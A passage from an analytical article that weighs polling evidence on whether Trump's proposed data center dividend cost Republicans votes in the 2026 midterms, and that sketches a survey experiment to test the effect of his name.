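These figures can't measure the reaction to the data center dividend, because Trump hadn't proposed it yet. They also don't show that the $5,000 promise lost Republicans 25 points. Nine in ten Democrats disapproved in the Reuters/Ipsos survey, and many of the people who told NBC they were "less likely" to support such a candidate were never going to vote Republican.

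The poll shows that voters can react badly to a cash offer from Trump, even when they would receive the money themselves. But some of them may have objected to the cost or to the link with the election, neither of which applies to the data center dividend. Others didn't believe they would be paid. The Los Angeles Times' *Gimmick or giveback?* (2026) quoted doubters at Trump's own rallies, and noted that he never delivered the $2,000 tariff dividends or the refunds from spending cuts he had promised earlier. Voters could easily have the same doubt about a data center dividend with no amount or timetable.

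### Other reasons Republicans lost

Republicans faced several larger problems before Trump mentioned either dividend. The president's party usually loses House seats in a midterm, and Democrats gained 40 in 2018, in Trump's first midterm, when data centers were not a national issue. The Korea Times put the Democrats' gain this time at 45 so far, though the wider popular-vote margin reported by NPR suggests a worse year for Republicans than 2018.

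High prices probably hurt Republicans most. Voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and most said inflation had been a hardship, according to exit polls reported by CBS News (2026). Most also said that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. The war had pushed up fuel prices, with regular gasoline at about $4.48 a gallon in September. In the NBC poll, 57% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed the war, and 43% said they meant their vote to signal opposition to Trump.

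Before proposing the dividend, Trump had insulted the people it would pay. Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election* quoted his Truth Social post about "backwards and poor" communities. The effects of the insult and the dividend are hard to separate, because both concerned data centers and came from Trump within weeks of each other. A rural Republican who stayed home over "Trump and data centers" might have been reacting to the insult, the dividend, or Trump's support for the industry all year. The insult seems more likely to have cost Republicans votes, since it attacked voters directly, while the dividend offered them something.

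### How many votes the dividend could have cost

The timing of some late changes in polling fits a backfire. In early September, likely voters trusted Republicans more than Democrats on data centers by 42% to 40% in a New York Times and Siena poll, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that after the election, a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue. If the two polls are comparable, the margin shifted 23 points toward Democrats during a period that included both of Trump's dividend remarks.

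The Hart and Times/Siena polls aren't very comparable. Hart polled voters in battlegrounds, where Democrats had been attacking Republicans over data centers for weeks, and its client, Climate Power, had an interest in the result. The Times and Siena surveyed likely voters nationally. Some of the change may be real, but the attack ads could explain it as easily as the dividend.

The Democrats' overall lead also grew, from 5 points among registered voters in NBC's September poll to 14 at the election. They led by nearly 9 among likely voters in the same Siena poll, so part of the difference comes from who turned out. Late-deciding voters and polling error could account for much of the rest.

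The dividend would have needed to make 0.5% of all voters switch from Republican to Democrat to move the national margin one point against Republicans, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. A Republican who stayed home would change it by only one. If 30% of voters had heard of the dividend, about one in 60 of them would have had to switch. That is possible, but those voters would have had to remain willing to vote Republican after the war, the prices and the insult, and then change their minds because Trump advised companies to pay communities.

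The dividend proposal almost certainly didn't decide who controls the House, since Republicans would have needed to win 42 of the Democrats' 259 seats to deny them a majority. It may have lost Republicans a few votes by keeping data centers in the news, or won them a few from people who liked the idea. The available evidence doesn't show which, so Heatmap's claim that the proposal "appears to have backfired" is too strong.

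### Testing the effect of Trump's name

A survey experiment could measure all three effects by keeping the payment the same and changing who proposes it. Every respondent would read about the same data center, and the pollster would randomly assign them to one of five versions:

- no payment and no mention of Trump
- $10,000 per household, proposed by the developer
- $10,000 per household, proposed by the county
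- $10,000 per household from the developer, proposed by Trump
- no payment, but Trump supports the data center

Everyone would then say whether they oppose the data center and which party they would vote for. If opposition were lower in the version with the developer's payment than in the version that mentions neither a payment nor Trump, the offer itself would be reducing opposition. If opposition were higher in the version with Trump's payment than in the one with the developer's, his name would be increasing it.

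The fifth version is necessary because Trump supported data centers long before he proposed a dividend. Comparing it with the version that describes his payment would show whether the dividend reduced support further or whether people were reacting to Trump himself. If both versions lowered Republican support equally, the dividend would have had no additional effect.

Detecting a 5-point change from 70% opposition would take about 1,300 people in each group. Detecting a 2-point change in the share voting Republican would take about 9,800 in each, or 49,000 in total, far more than most pollsters can afford. Detecting smaller effects on votes would be impractical, even though they could decide a close seat.

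The experiment would also make every respondent read about the dividend, which many voters in October had probably never heard of. The Economist's weekly survey already covers the real campaign, so its analysts could check whether the gap between people near data centers and everyone else widened faster after 29 September or 21 October. The gap had grown by only about a point a month since May, so two weeks of data might not be enough to show a change. Reinterviewing September's respondents would be more sensitive, because a pollster could see who had switched and ask whether they had heard of the dividend before they voted.
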